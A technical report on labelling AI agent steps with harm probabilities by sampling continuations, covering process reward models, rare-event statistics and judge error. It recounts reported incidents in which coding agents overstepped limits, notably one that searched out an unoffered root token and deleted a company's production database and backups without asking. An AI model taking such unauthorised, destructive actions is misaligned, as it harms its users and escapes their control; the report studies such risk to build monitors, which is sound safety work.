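# Estimating the Harm Probability of Agent Steps by Sampling Continuations

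## How sampled continuations give each agent step a harm label

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions. It calls a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, reads the response, and acts again until it stops. Harm often appears many actions after the choice that led to it. One way to estimate the risk of a single action is to return to that point in the run, let the agent continue from there many times, and count how many continuations end in harm. The harmful fraction becomes the action's label, and with enough labels one can train a second model to predict the risk without rerunning the agent. The technique comes from research on mathematical reasoning, which uses it to grade the steps of a worked solution. Searches up to October 2026 found no published system that implements the full method for tool-using agents, though most of the parts exist separately.

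### A deleted database

On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Notebookcheck, the founder, Jer Crane, had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment (a separate copy of the system for testing), where it ran into a credential mismatch. Without asking first, it set out to delete a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway and searched for an API token, a key that would authorise the deletion. The token it misused was a root token, according to Crane's account in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. A single call removed the database and its volume-level backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.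 These details come mainly from Crane himself.

A simplified version of that run, with invented calls and counts, can serve as a test case. The task is to get a staging deployment working again.

1. The agent reads the deployment log.
2. It reruns the deployment script, which fails because of a credential mismatch.
3. It concludes that a fresh storage volume would clear the mismatch, and lists the account's volumes to find the one to delete.
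4. It searches the project's files for an API token and finds one with rights over the whole account.
5. It sends a harmless request to check that the token works.
6. It sends the delete request. The volume holds the production database, and the backups go with it.

More than one step could be blamed for the data loss. Step 6 destroyed the data, and any rule against deleting production databases would catch it, but by then the agent already had a plan and a working token. Step 4 also looks bad, since nobody had offered the agent that token. Step 3 is a read-only call of a kind that agents routinely make without incident, but it is where the agent settled on deletion as the fix. A monitor trained to flag only step 6 would learn to recognise delete requests and would give no warning before one arrived.

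### Definitions

An agent step is one action by the agent, such as a tool call or a message, together with the reasoning that precedes it. The prefix $x_t$ is everything in the run up to and including step $t$, but not the tool's reply to that step. A policy $\pi$ is a model with its sampling settings, and it assigns a probability to each possible next step. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) also includes the agent's runtime in the policy, which is the software that turns the model's output into valid tool calls. That seems right because the same model can behave differently in a different runtime, and so carry a different risk.

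Continuing an agent's run from a prefix requires the state of the environment as well as the text. In the formal set-up of *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, a tool call returns an observation to the model and may also change the environment's state, so the state of a run includes files and databases outside the conversation.

The harm judge $J$ takes a finished run $\tau$ and returns 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. It can be a rule, a program or another model. *AgentBoundary* (2026), which evaluates the safety of tool-using agents, has an indicator that equals 1 when a run "proposes or executes a forbidden side effect". If a permission check had blocked the delete request in step 6, this indicator would still return 1 because the agent proposed the deletion, while a script that checks whether the database exists would return 0. Recoverable damage can also be labelled either way. In Tom's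 Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the law professor William Baude lost a year of lecture notes to an agent and later got them back from Dropbox. Somebody has to decide whether that counts as harm before labelling starts, because all the labels depend on the answer.

With those pieces in place, the harm probability is the chance that a run continued from a given prefix by a given policy ends up harmful:

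$$h^{\pi}(x_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_t)}\left[J(\tau)\right] = \Pr\left(J(\tau)=1 \mid x_t, \pi\right)$$

The expectation runs over everything that can still vary after the prefix, which means the agent's later choices and any randomness in how the tools respond. Nobody can compute it exactly, so one samples. A rollout is one continuation of the run from the prefix to its end, and $K$ is the number of rollouts from that prefix. The estimate is the harmful share:

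$$\hat{h}(x_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J\left(\tau^{(k)}\right)$$

This number between 0 and 1 is the soft label. Comparing it with a threshold gives a hard label of yes or no. The soft label is an unbiased estimate of $h$ at any $K$, so its average over many repeated labellings approaches $h$.

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) defines a closely related quantity for whole runs, a safety score $S$ equal to the likelihood that the agent's trajectory is judged safe. Before the first step of a run, $h$ is roughly $1-S$. This is approximate because $S$ counts only trajectories within a set budget, and the framework treats the environment's responses as fixed once the agent's calls are known.

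The rollout policy is the model that produces the continuations, and the target policy is the agent whose risk the label is meant to describe. They can be the same model, but when they aren't, the label measures the risk of the rollout policy rather than the target policy.

### The labelling procedure

The full procedure has seven parts.

1. Let the target policy work through a set of tasks. Store every step, along with enough of the environment to rebuild it later.
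2. Choose the prefixes to label, either all of them or a selection.
3. For each chosen prefix, restore the environment to how it stood when the agent issued that step, and load the conversation up to the same point.
4. Let the rollout policy continue to the end $K$ times, each time from its own fresh copy of that state.
5. Run the harm judge on each finished rollout.
6. Average the verdicts into a soft label.
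7. Train a harm model, which takes a prefix and outputs a predicted harm probability $f_\theta(x)$, on the labelled prefixes.

A harm model is a variety of process reward model, the general name for a model trained to score each intermediate step of a piece of work and not only its final result. The usual training objective is cross-entropy, which for soft labels reads

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{x}\left[\hat{h}(x)\log f_\theta(x) + \left(1-\hat{h}(x)\right)\log\left(1-f_\theta(x)\right)\right]$$

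For a single prefix, setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $f_\theta$ to zero gives $f_\theta = \hat{h}$. If the data contain many noisy labels for prefixes that the model can't distinguish, the best output is the average of those labels, which tends towards the average $h$ of the prefixes. So sampling noise in soft labels makes training less efficient but doesn't bias the predictions. Hard labels do introduce bias. With a threshold of one half, prefixes with $h = 0.05$ and $h = 0.4$ are both mostly labelled "no", although the second is eight times as likely to lead to harm.

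*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) writes the objective in this form for both kinds of label in mathematics, and *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses it with soft labels on about 200,000 mathematical reasoning trajectories. The gradient with respect to the model's raw score (the number that a sigmoid function turns into a probability) is $f_\theta - \hat{h}$, which is small for a label of 0.5 only while the prediction is also near 0.5. *From Static to Dynamic* is therefore only partly right to claim that uncertain labels, those near 0.5, contribute weaker gradients and so act as a regulariser.

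Now the database run, with $K = 8$:

| Prefix ends with | Harmful rollouts of 8 | Soft label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 0 | 0 | |
| Step 1, reads the log | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2, reruns the script | 1 | 0.125 | +0.125 |
| Step 3, settles on deletion, lists volumes | 5 | 0.625 | +0.5 |
| Step 4, finds the token | 6 | 0.75 | +0.125 |
| Step 5, tests the token | 6 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Step 6, deletes the volume | none needed | 1 | +0.25 |

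After step 2, the agent repairs the credential or asks for help in seven of eight rollouts. After step 3, with the plan to delete a volume already in its context, it avoids data loss in only three of eight. In two of those it asks the user which volume belongs to staging, and in the third it reads the volume's name more carefully. The label changes most at step 3, three steps before any data is lost.

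The change at step $t$ is $\Delta_t = h(x_t) - h(x_{t-1})$. If $h$ equals the judge's verdict once the run is over, the changes add up to $J(\tau) - h(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the task alone. In the example that is $1 - 0$, so the table splits the whole outcome among the six steps. If the policy that produced the run also produces the rollouts, the expected value of $\Delta_t$ before step $t$ is sampled is zero. A positive change therefore means that the step was worse than this policy's average step from that point.

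If an agent nearly always deletes a volume when it meets a credential error, $h$ is high from the first prefix where the error is bound to occur. No later step raises it much, so the method finds no dangerous decision in the run. The danger comes from the agent's habits and shows up in the level of $h$ rather than in its changes.

The change at step 3 reflects both the script's error message, which arrived after step 2, and the agent's response to it. An extra batch of rollouts from the point between the two would show how much of the change came from the message and how much from the agent's decision. In work on mathematics, Setlur and colleagues' process advantage verifiers use a similar measure of change. According to *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), they add a term to the ordinary rollout score for the improvement that a reference policy makes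 relative to the previous step.

Eight rollouts is also a small sample. A difference of one harmful rollout between neighbouring prefixes is almost no evidence of a real change, and even the jump from one to five is weaker evidence than it looks. If the six harmful outcomes were distributed at random among those sixteen rollouts, the earlier prefix would get one or none of them about 6% of the time.

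### Violation now, or harm later

A step label can indicate either whether the step itself is a violation or how likely harm is from that point on. People easily confuse the two because both look like a safety score attached to a step.

*DreamGuard* (2026), which proposes a system for checking an agent's actions while it runs, labels violations. Its rule selects the "first hazard step" of an unsafe run, the earliest proposed action whose execution would cause a concrete hazardous outcome or transition. The rule explicitly excludes actions that are merely sensitive or look unsafe. Where a benchmark had no reliable step labels, GPT-5.1 proposed them, two people reviewed them independently, and adjudication settled disagreements. On the database run, the rule would most likely select step 6, or possibly the unauthorised use of the token in step 5. It would not select step 3, because listing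 volumes causes no harm.

Rollouts select step 3 because of what tends to follow it. Conversely, a step can be a violation and still get a label near zero. This happens if an agent opens a confidential file it had no legitimate reason to open, closes it and finishes its task, and the judge looks only for data loss.

The same confusion arose in research on mathematical reasoning. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes process reward models, which evaluate whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict whether the solution will reach the right answer. Rollout labels measure whether the solution is likely to succeed, so using them to train a process reward model mixes the two. *SCAN* (2025) argues that a model trained this way estimates only the chance that the particular model generating the continuations will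 get the answer right. That model sometimes recovers from a wrong step or fails after a correct one.

This is a defect for a mathematician who wants to know where a proof goes wrong, but someone who wants early warning of harm needs a forecast. For that purpose, the objection only means that the rollouts should come from the agent whose risk is being estimated, or a similar one.

The choice also affects how steps after a mistake are labeled. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a common convention in mathematics, which is to find the first wrong step, mark every step before it correct, and mark every step after it incorrect. In a version of the database run where the agent picks deletion at step 3 and then asks the user for permission at step 4, this convention would mark the question incorrect. With rollout labels,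 $h$ correctly drops at step 4.

### Where the technique comes from

In *MATH-SHEPHERD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) set out to train a process reward model without having people grade individual steps. They defined the quality of a reasoning step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, a model they called the completer finishes the solution $N$ times from that step ($N$ is $K$ in this report), and a program compares each final answer with the known one. Their soft estimate is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. Their hard estimate is 1 if at least one does, and 0 otherwise.

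In the main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model, LLemma-7B, produced eight completions per step. This gave about 170,000 annotated solutions for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 270,000 for MATH, a set of competition problems. To check the labels, the team graded 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a larger completer, LLaMA2-70B, and four completions per step, the hard estimates agreed with the human grades 86% of the time. More completions made the hard estimates worse, apparently because a flawed step had more chances to reach the right answer by luck, but brought the soft estimates closer to the human grades. Verifiers trained on either kind of label performed about equally well, and the team used hard labels for convenience.

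The labels were useful for training: reinforcement learning with the step scores as reward raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Much of that gain doesn't need step labels, since a reward model that scored only whole solutions raised accuracy to 81.8% and 31.3%. In one exam problem from the paper, a candidate solution gets a sum wrong in its second step. Its score falls from 0.99 to 0.53 at that step and to 0.38 by step 6, much as $h$ rises in the database run. The whole-solution model gave the same wrong answer 0.84, higher than the 0.73 it gave a correct one.

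Wang and colleagues noted that the completions take a lot of computing, though they cost less than human graders, and that the labels contain noise whose effect on the trained model remained unclear. Larger completers gave better labels, and one trained without the test questions in its data gave markedly worse ones.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, a method that reduces the number of rollouts needed. A process reward model needs labels only up to the first wrong step, and OmegaPRM finds that step by binary search. It starts with a solution whose final answer is wrong and runs rollouts from the midpoint. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the first half is presumably fine and the error lies in the second half. If none does, the error is very likely in the first half. The search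 repeats on the half with the suspected error until a single step remains. For a solution of $M$ steps, this takes on the order of $K \log M$ rollouts instead of $KM$. OmegaPRM also keeps old rollouts in a tree so that later searches can start from them.

Using eight rollouts per estimate, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labels, where the exhaustive method produced 200,000 with the same amount of compute. They trained on 1.5 million of them. In their main result, a Gemini Pro model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%. Majority voting over 64 answers reached 67.2% on its own, so the process reward model added about two points. In a smaller comparison, training on soft labels led to 70.1% of steps being classified correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels.

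Later work reduced computation further by dropping the separate rollouts. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, sampled 64 solutions per problem, merged equivalent steps into a tree and labelled each step with the share of solutions passing through it that were correct. This took about 5% of the computation Math-Shepherd needed. Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025), in *SPARE*, had a model compare each solution with a reference solution in one pass, which was 2.6 times faster than rollouts and about as accurate on hand-labelled steps. Xu and colleagues also found hard labels slightly better than soft ones, the reverse of the OmegaPRM result, so the results on mathematics don't establish which kind of label is better.

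Their timings also show a much smaller saving from binary search than the 75-fold figure. On 100 problems, Math-Shepherd, which tests every step, used 19.8 times as many GPU hours as SCOPE, while OmegaPRM, which uses binary search, used 9.8 times as many. Binary search therefore only about halved the GPU hours. The two comparisons measure different things (the 75-fold figure counts labels per unit of computing, and the timings count the time to build a dataset), but Xu and colleagues give a plausible reason for the modest saving: mathematical solutions usually have fewer than ten steps, so there isn't much to search. Agent runs can be far longer, and in a run of 100 steps, binary search would test about seven prefixes.

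The search carries over to harm if we also assume that the label crosses the threshold once and then stays above it. On the database run, with a threshold of one half, the search tests step 3 (0.625, above) and then step 2 (0.125, below). It identifies step 3 as the crossing after 16 rollouts, instead of the 48 in the table. If an agent drifts into danger, asks for permission, and later drifts back into danger, the label crosses the threshold more than once, and the search finds one crossing without indicating that there are others.

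### From success to harm

Replacing "reaches the correct answer" with "ends in harm" leaves the formulas alone and changes nearly everything about how they behave in practice.

Harm is rare in any agent that people would deploy, whereas mathematical pipelines are built for events that happen often. Luo and colleagues filtered out questions that were too easy or too hard for their model, and Xu and colleagues removed every problem that the model always or never solved. The same filter on harm would remove most ordinary tasks, because for a prefix with $h = 0.001$, all eight rollouts are harmless 99.2% of the time, which makes the label exactly zero.

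The "at least one" rule for hard labels also fails when the labels measure harm instead of correctness. Models rarely reach a right answer from a wrong step, so a single correct continuation is decent evidence that a partial solution contains no fatal error. One harmful continuation, however, shows only that the run can still go wrong, which is true of almost any run in which the agent has permission to delete things. With enough continuations, the rule would mark nearly every step as harmful.

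The label also depends on how accurately the judge identifies harm. A program can check a mathematical answer against an answer key, and Luo and colleagues list the need for such a key as a limitation that would have to be removed before the method could handle open-ended tasks. The database example is easy because a script can test whether the production tables still exist. For a leaked secret or a misleading report to the user, the judge will usually be another model, and more rollouts don't reduce its error rate. Suppose the true $h$ is 1% and the judge catches every real harm but also flags 2% of harmless runs. The label then settles at about 3%, and about two thirds of that is false alarms.

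Finally, an agent's actions change things outside the text. In OmegaPRM, the state after a step is the earlier text plus the new step, so you can go back by deleting text. Returning to the point before step 6 of the database run requires a copy of the database from before that step.

The copy must also be fully separate from the live files. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a developer told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. One test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned up the copy, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files, along with the stored history that could have restored them. If a labelling run had used this copy as its sandbox, its rollouts would have gone through the same junctions, and after the first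 deletion the remaining rollouts would have had no intact starting point.

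## What sampling theory says about rare harms

Eight rollouts per step gave usable labels in the database example because its bad steps ended in data loss more than half the time. Most steps of a deployed agent are far safer, and eight rollouts from them will nearly always show no harm. We can use elementary statistics to calculate how reliable such a label is, assuming for now that the rollouts from a prefix are independent and the judge makes no mistakes.

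### The error in a single label

Each rollout is then a coin flip that comes up harmful with probability $h$. One verdict has variance $h(1-h)$, and averaging $K$ of them divides this by $K$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{h}) = \frac{h(1-h)}{K}$$

The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the label and the true $h$. For $h = 0.001$ and 16 rollouts it is about 0.008, which sounds small but is eight times $h$ itself. The relative error is more informative:

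$$\frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{h})}}{h} = \sqrt{\frac{1-h}{hK}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{hK}}$$

Here $hK$ is the expected number of harmful rollouts. Reducing the relative error to 50% requires about four harmful rollouts, however rare the harm is.

The chance that none of $K$ rollouts is harmful is $(1-h)^K$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $K$ shows that it takes roughly $3/h$ rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful one.

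| True $h$ | Standard error, $K=16$ | Relative error, $K=16$ | Chance that all 16 are harmless | $K$ for a 95% chance of one harmful rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 75% | 19% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 249% | 85% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 790% | 98% | 2,995 |

With 16 rollouts, the smallest label above zero is 1/16, or 0.0625. A prefix with $h = 0.001$ therefore gets either zero or a label at least 62 times too high. The label is still unbiased, because many zeros and a few large overestimates average out to 0.001.

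The same happens with plain text answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that safety evaluations usually sample one or a few outputs per query, and finds that repeated sampling eventually produces a harmful output for significantly more queries.

### What a clean set of rollouts rules out

If all $K$ rollouts are harmless, the largest $h$ that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is about $3/K$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends it for samples above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. For smaller samples, the exact limit is slightly lower than $3/K$. Sixteen harmless rollouts rule out an $h$ above 17%, and eight rule out an $h$ above 31%. So the two zeros at the top of the database table are compatible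 with a chance of data loss as high as 31%. Ruling out an $h$ above 0.001 takes about 3,000 harmless rollouts from that one prefix.

Using $3/K$ as the label would be a mistake. At $K = 16$, every ordinary step would be labelled with a risk of almost a fifth, and combining several such numbers would compound the pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. A Bayesian estimate is less extreme, but with so little data it mostly reflects the prior, the distribution assumed for $h$ before any rollouts. After 16 clean rollouts, a uniform prior gives an average $h$ of 5.6%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" choice, gives 2.9%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, make this objection generally and recommend a prior that uses whatever else one knows.

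The rule of three also requires independent observations. Rollouts from one prefix are independent for estimating the risk at that prefix, but not for estimating the average risk over many tasks, because 16 rollouts of one task mostly repeat the same situation. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* had a similar problem because children received a dental treatment several times. Nobody had an adverse reaction, so the analysis could not estimate how strongly reactions in the same child were correlated, and it reported bounds for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. For 100 prefixes with 16 clean rollouts each, the usual adjustment for these correlations gives upper bounds on the average risk of 0.19%, 1.6% and 3%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives risk bounds for agents from tests without failures and notes that these bounds can also fail if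 attempts share a hidden cause or if the prepared starting states differ from those the agent reaches in deployment.

### Hard labels

If a prefix is labeled harmful whenever any of its $K$ rollouts ends in harm, it receives that label with probability $1-(1-h)^K$. For a prefix with $h = 0.01$, this probability is 8% at $K = 8$, 15% at $K = 16$ and 47% at $K = 64$, although the agent's risk is the same in all three cases. Two datasets built with different $K$ therefore can't share a threshold, and a pipeline that runs extra rollouts on suspicious prefixes will label them harmful more often partly because of the extra rollouts.

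For rare harms, this distortion can at least be reversed. When $hK$ is small, the probability of a "harmful" label is close to $hK$, so a model trained on such labels learns to predict roughly $K$ times the true risk. If $K$ was the same for every label, dividing the prediction by $K$ approximately recovers the true risk. Little information is lost either, since at $h = 0.001$ and $K = 16$ about 99% of the positive labels rest on a single harmful rollout. Such labels are fragile, though. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models rollout labels as binomial counts and concludes that positives with the fewest successful continuations behind them are the noisiest.

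A high threshold hides rare harms, and running more rollouts does not fix this. With a threshold of one half and 16 rollouts, a prefix with a one-in-ten chance of destroying the database is labeled "harmless" more than 99.99% of the time, the same label a prefix with no risk gets.

The results on thresholds from mathematical reasoning don't transfer to agent harms. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on 3 million samples with eight completions per step. Performance fell as the threshold rose, and the best rule called a step wrong only when all eight completions failed. Copied literally, that rule would call an agent step harmful only when all eight rollouts ended in harm. If $h$ is 0.625 for step 3 of the database run, the rule would label that step harmful about 2% of the time.

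In the same experiments, hard labels clearly beat soft ones once a second model had filtered the data. The paper gives two reasons. The first is that a step is either correct or not, so a label of 0.7 on a correct step is wrong. The second is that eight completions give a crude estimate. The first reason doesn't apply to harm, where we want to know the probability itself. The second applies even more strongly to rare harms, but thresholding the same eight completions adds no information.

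### Changes between steps

The change $\Delta_t$ from one prefix to the next is what points to a particular decision, and it is harder to measure than $h$. The errors of the two labels add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\Delta}_t) = \frac{h(x_t)\,(1-h(x_t)) + h(x_{t-1})\,(1-h(x_{t-1}))}{K}$$

If the harm probabilities before and after a step are similar, the standard error of the change is about 1.4 times that of a single label, while the change is usually much smaller than either probability. Suppose a step doubles the risk from 0.01 to 0.02. It takes 196 rollouts for the label of 0.02 to be two standard errors above zero, but 1,180 from each of the two prefixes for the change of 0.01 to reach the same threshold.

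*The Variance of Thought* (2026) works out a case in which success requires the right choice at every one of a series of forks. We can read "success" as harm that needs several bad choices in a row. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent makes the bad choice at this step, and $P$ the chance that harm follows once it has. The number of rollouts at which the step's effect equals its standard error is

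$$n = \frac{1}{(1-p)^2}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}$$

even if we already know the risk before the step exactly. With $P = 0.01$, a choice that the agent makes half the time takes 396 rollouts, and a habitual one, which it makes 90% of the time, takes 9,900.

Ratios are even worse. *GenPRM* (2025) labels a mathematical step by dividing the score after it by the score before it. In mathematics, a zero score before the step means the solution has already failed, and *GenPRM* handles that case separately. With harm, a zero score is normal. At $h = 0.01$ and $K = 16$, 85% of the ratios would have a zero denominator.

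The one direct measurement on agents comes from *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (Labarta, Pahde and colleagues, 2026), which had agents repair faults in a simulated computer network. An exact model of the network showed which actions made things worse. For 102 actions by one agent, the team also ran four continuations from the state before and the state after each action, and compared the shares that ended in a repaired network. The difference was zero for 75 of the actions, including all 19 harmful ones.

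With only four continuations per state, the standard error can reach 0.25, but noise doesn't explain this result. In 101 of the 102 starting states, either all four continuations succeeded or all four failed. A state with an even chance of repair would produce such a result only one time in eight. Labarta and colleagues suggest that the outcome was already close to settled under this agent. In most of these states the agent was going to fail anyway, so breaking one more thing didn't lower its chances. A judge that checked for new damage rather than eventual repair might well have detected some of the 19.

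### Pooling evidence across prefixes

There is a good reply to much of this, which is that nobody needs an accurate label for each prefix. The labels are training data, and the harm model can combine them. The cross-entropy loss for a soft label from $K$ rollouts is exactly the average of the losses for $K$ separate yes-or-no examples:

$$-\left[\hat{h}\log f + (1-\hat{h})\log(1-f)\right] = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[J_k\log f + (1-J_k)\log(1-f)\right]$$

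where $J_k$ is the verdict on rollout $k$ and $f$ the model's prediction. So 16 rollouts from one prefix amount to 16 single-rollout examples that happen to share a prefix. Sixteen different prefixes with one rollout each provide as many verdicts and more variety, and since the label is unbiased even at $K = 1$, nothing in the loss favours a large $K$.

Work on nested simulation, which draws scenarios and then several outcomes within each, reaches a similar conclusion under some conditions. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) considers summaries over scenarios, such as a quantile of the risk. If nothing connects one scenario to another, a budget of $\Gamma$ samples should go to about $\Gamma^{2/3}$ scenarios with $\Gamma^{1/3}$ samples each, and the error shrinks like $\Gamma^{-1/3}$. If the expected outcome varies smoothly enough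 from scenario to scenario, a constant number of samples per scenario is enough, and the error shrinks like $\Gamma^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, a million rollouts would be split into 10,000 prefixes with 100 rollouts each in the first case, and on the order of a million prefixes with a few rollouts each in the second.

The smooth case also assumes that the scenarios fill a bounded region without gaps. Agent prefixes probably don't satisfy this. Smoothness is doubtful too, because in the database run, changing one word in a volume's name can turn a routine cleanup into a disaster.

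If pooling works, the total number of harmful rollouts matters more than $K$. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proved this for logistic regression, and *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) extended it to a wider class of smooth models. The error in the fitted parameters scales inversely with the square root of the number of positive cases and does not depend on the total size of the dataset. The theorem assumes that the event is rare for all values of the features. Agent harm is probably more concentrated, since an agent that has decided to delete a volume may be more likely than not to lose the data.

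Suppose we have 10,000 prefixes with $K = 16$ and an average $h$ of 0.0001. About 16 of the 160,000 rollouts will be harmful, give or take four, which is enough to estimate the average risk to within about 25%. How much a model can learn about individual steps depends on how those 16 are spread across the prefixes.

Suppose that in 1,000 of the prefixes the agent holds a token with rights over the whole account, and that all the risk is in those prefixes, at $h = 0.001$ each. A single label is nearly useless on its own, because 98% of these prefixes get a zero, as all the other prefixes do. But the labels are conclusive when pooled, because all 16 harms fall in the same tenth of the data. That would happen by chance about once in $10^{16}$ tries, so the pattern would remain significant even after a search through a million candidate features. A harm model could learn to predict about 0.001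 for such prefixes, which is a sixtieth of the smallest nonzero label.

Suppose instead that the risk is 0.0001 everywhere. The harms then occur in continuations of 16 unrelated prefixes, each of which gets a label of about 0.0625, and a model can learn nothing from the labels beyond the average risk. A flexible model may still memorise the 16 prefixes and predict higher risk from whatever features they happen to share.

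Suppose instead that two prefixes have $h = 0.5$ and the rest have $h = 0$. The labels immediately identify both. But the 16 harmful rollouts give the model only two distinct examples for learning to recognise danger elsewhere, because the eight from each prefix are variations on the same situation.

Pooling works when many prefixes share a cause of harm that the model can detect from the text, and when enough harmful rollouts of each kind come from different prefixes. A common rule of thumb in regression is ten events per predictor, which would allow one or two predictors for the 16 harms here. A harm model built on a pretrained language model starts with useful features and may need fewer events, but 16 is still very few when divided among lost data, leaked secrets and misleading reports. In a more extreme case, *Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (2017) simulated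 a million records with two positive cases. In 110 of 1,000 random resamples of the data, a regression with a single predictor had no solution, presumably in most cases because the resample had missed both positives.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Let $s$ be the share of harmful runs that the judge catches and $a$ the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. The flagged share, in the standard formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses, is

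$$p = s\,h + a\,(1-h)$$

A judge that detects 95% of harmful rollouts and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones would be a good judge. If $h = 0.001$, 100 of every 100,000 rollouts are harmful, and the judge flags 95 of them along with 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About nine in ten positive labels are then false, and the average label is 0.011 instead of 0.001. At the average risk of 0.0001 from the pooling example, the judge would catch about 15 real harms and raise about 1,600 false alarms.

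Solving the formula for $h$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, $h = (p-a)/(s-a)$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judge-based evaluations, with $s$ and $a$ estimated from examples that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when $s - a$ is small. For rare harms, it is also sensitive to small errors in $a$, even with a good judge. If $h = 0.001$ and we take the false-alarm rate to be 1% when it is actually 0.9%, the corrected estimate is negative. Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, half the size of $h$, takes nearly 40,000 runs that people have confirmed as harmless.

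Actual calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how well GPT-5.4 recognised similar review comments, using 164 pairs, 94 of them dissimilar. The model wrongly matched three of the 94, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The analysis sets the corrected estimate to zero whenever the share of pairs flagged as similar is below that rate, so a harm judge with this calibration couldn't distinguish a risk of 0.1% from none.

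The harm model can tolerate random false alarms, since they raise every prediction by about the same amount and leave the ranking mostly intact. But a judge is more likely to err on particular kinds of run, such as those full of permission changes and security commands. Pooling then makes the predictions worse, because the model learns to predict the false alarms.

Rechecking the flagged runs helps, and people or a stronger judge can manage 1,600, but it doesn't find the harms that the first judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model judge on transaction agents in production and estimated that it caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. The paper concludes that a flagged share near zero from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate.

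### Sampling more risky prefixes

Since harmful rollouts carry most of the information, it makes sense to run more rollouts where harm is likely. In the token example, spending all 160,000 rollouts on the 1,000 risky prefixes would yield 160 harmful ones instead of 16. Past incidents, adversarial test tasks or an early version of the harm model can all suggest where to look. Some rollouts should still go to randomly chosen prefixes, or the harm model will never see the dangers that nobody thought of. (Importance sampling and splitting go further and steer the continuations themselves towards harm.)

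The correction depends on how the prefixes were selected. Choosing them by their content, before running any rollouts, leaves $h$ for each prefix unchanged, but the dataset average no longer matches the average in deployment. If half the rollouts come from the token group, the average label is about 0.0005, while the deployed agent's average risk is 0.0001. Weighting each prefix by its frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the dataset corrects the average. The weights also matter when a harm model is too simple to fit both groups well, because without them the fit would favour the group with more data.

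Selecting by outcome changes the probabilities themselves. Someone who keeps every harmful rollout but only a fraction $\rho$ of the harmless ones multiplies the odds of harm by $1/\rho$ at every prefix, and the trained model's prediction $f$ needs the reverse adjustment:

$$\frac{h}{1-h} = \rho\,\frac{f}{1-f}$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, a prediction of 0.5 means a risk of about 0.01, and a prediction of 0.09 means about 0.001. Without this conversion, a monitor would raise alarms about agent steps that are nearly always fine.

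Discarding harmless examples loses little precision as long as those kept far outnumber the harmful ones. In the simplest case, keeping one harmless example per harmful one doubles the variance of the fitted parameters, while keeping ten adds only a tenth. Duplicating the harmful examples instead adds no information, and Wang shows that it can even make the estimates less efficient. But discarding saves only training time. The theory comes from settings such as advertising clicks, where the data already exist. For agents, running the rollouts takes a lot of compute, and discarding them afterward saves none of it, whereas choosing the prefixes well reduces the number of rollouts needed.

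### Severe harms below the resolution of the labels

How much a risk matters depends on the damage as well as the probability. A step with a 10% chance of a mess that costs \$100 to clean up has an expected cost of \$10, while a step with a 0.01% chance of a \$10 million loss has an expected cost of \$1,000. With 16 rollouts, the first step gets a nonzero label 81% of the time, but the second gets a label of zero 99.8% of the time.

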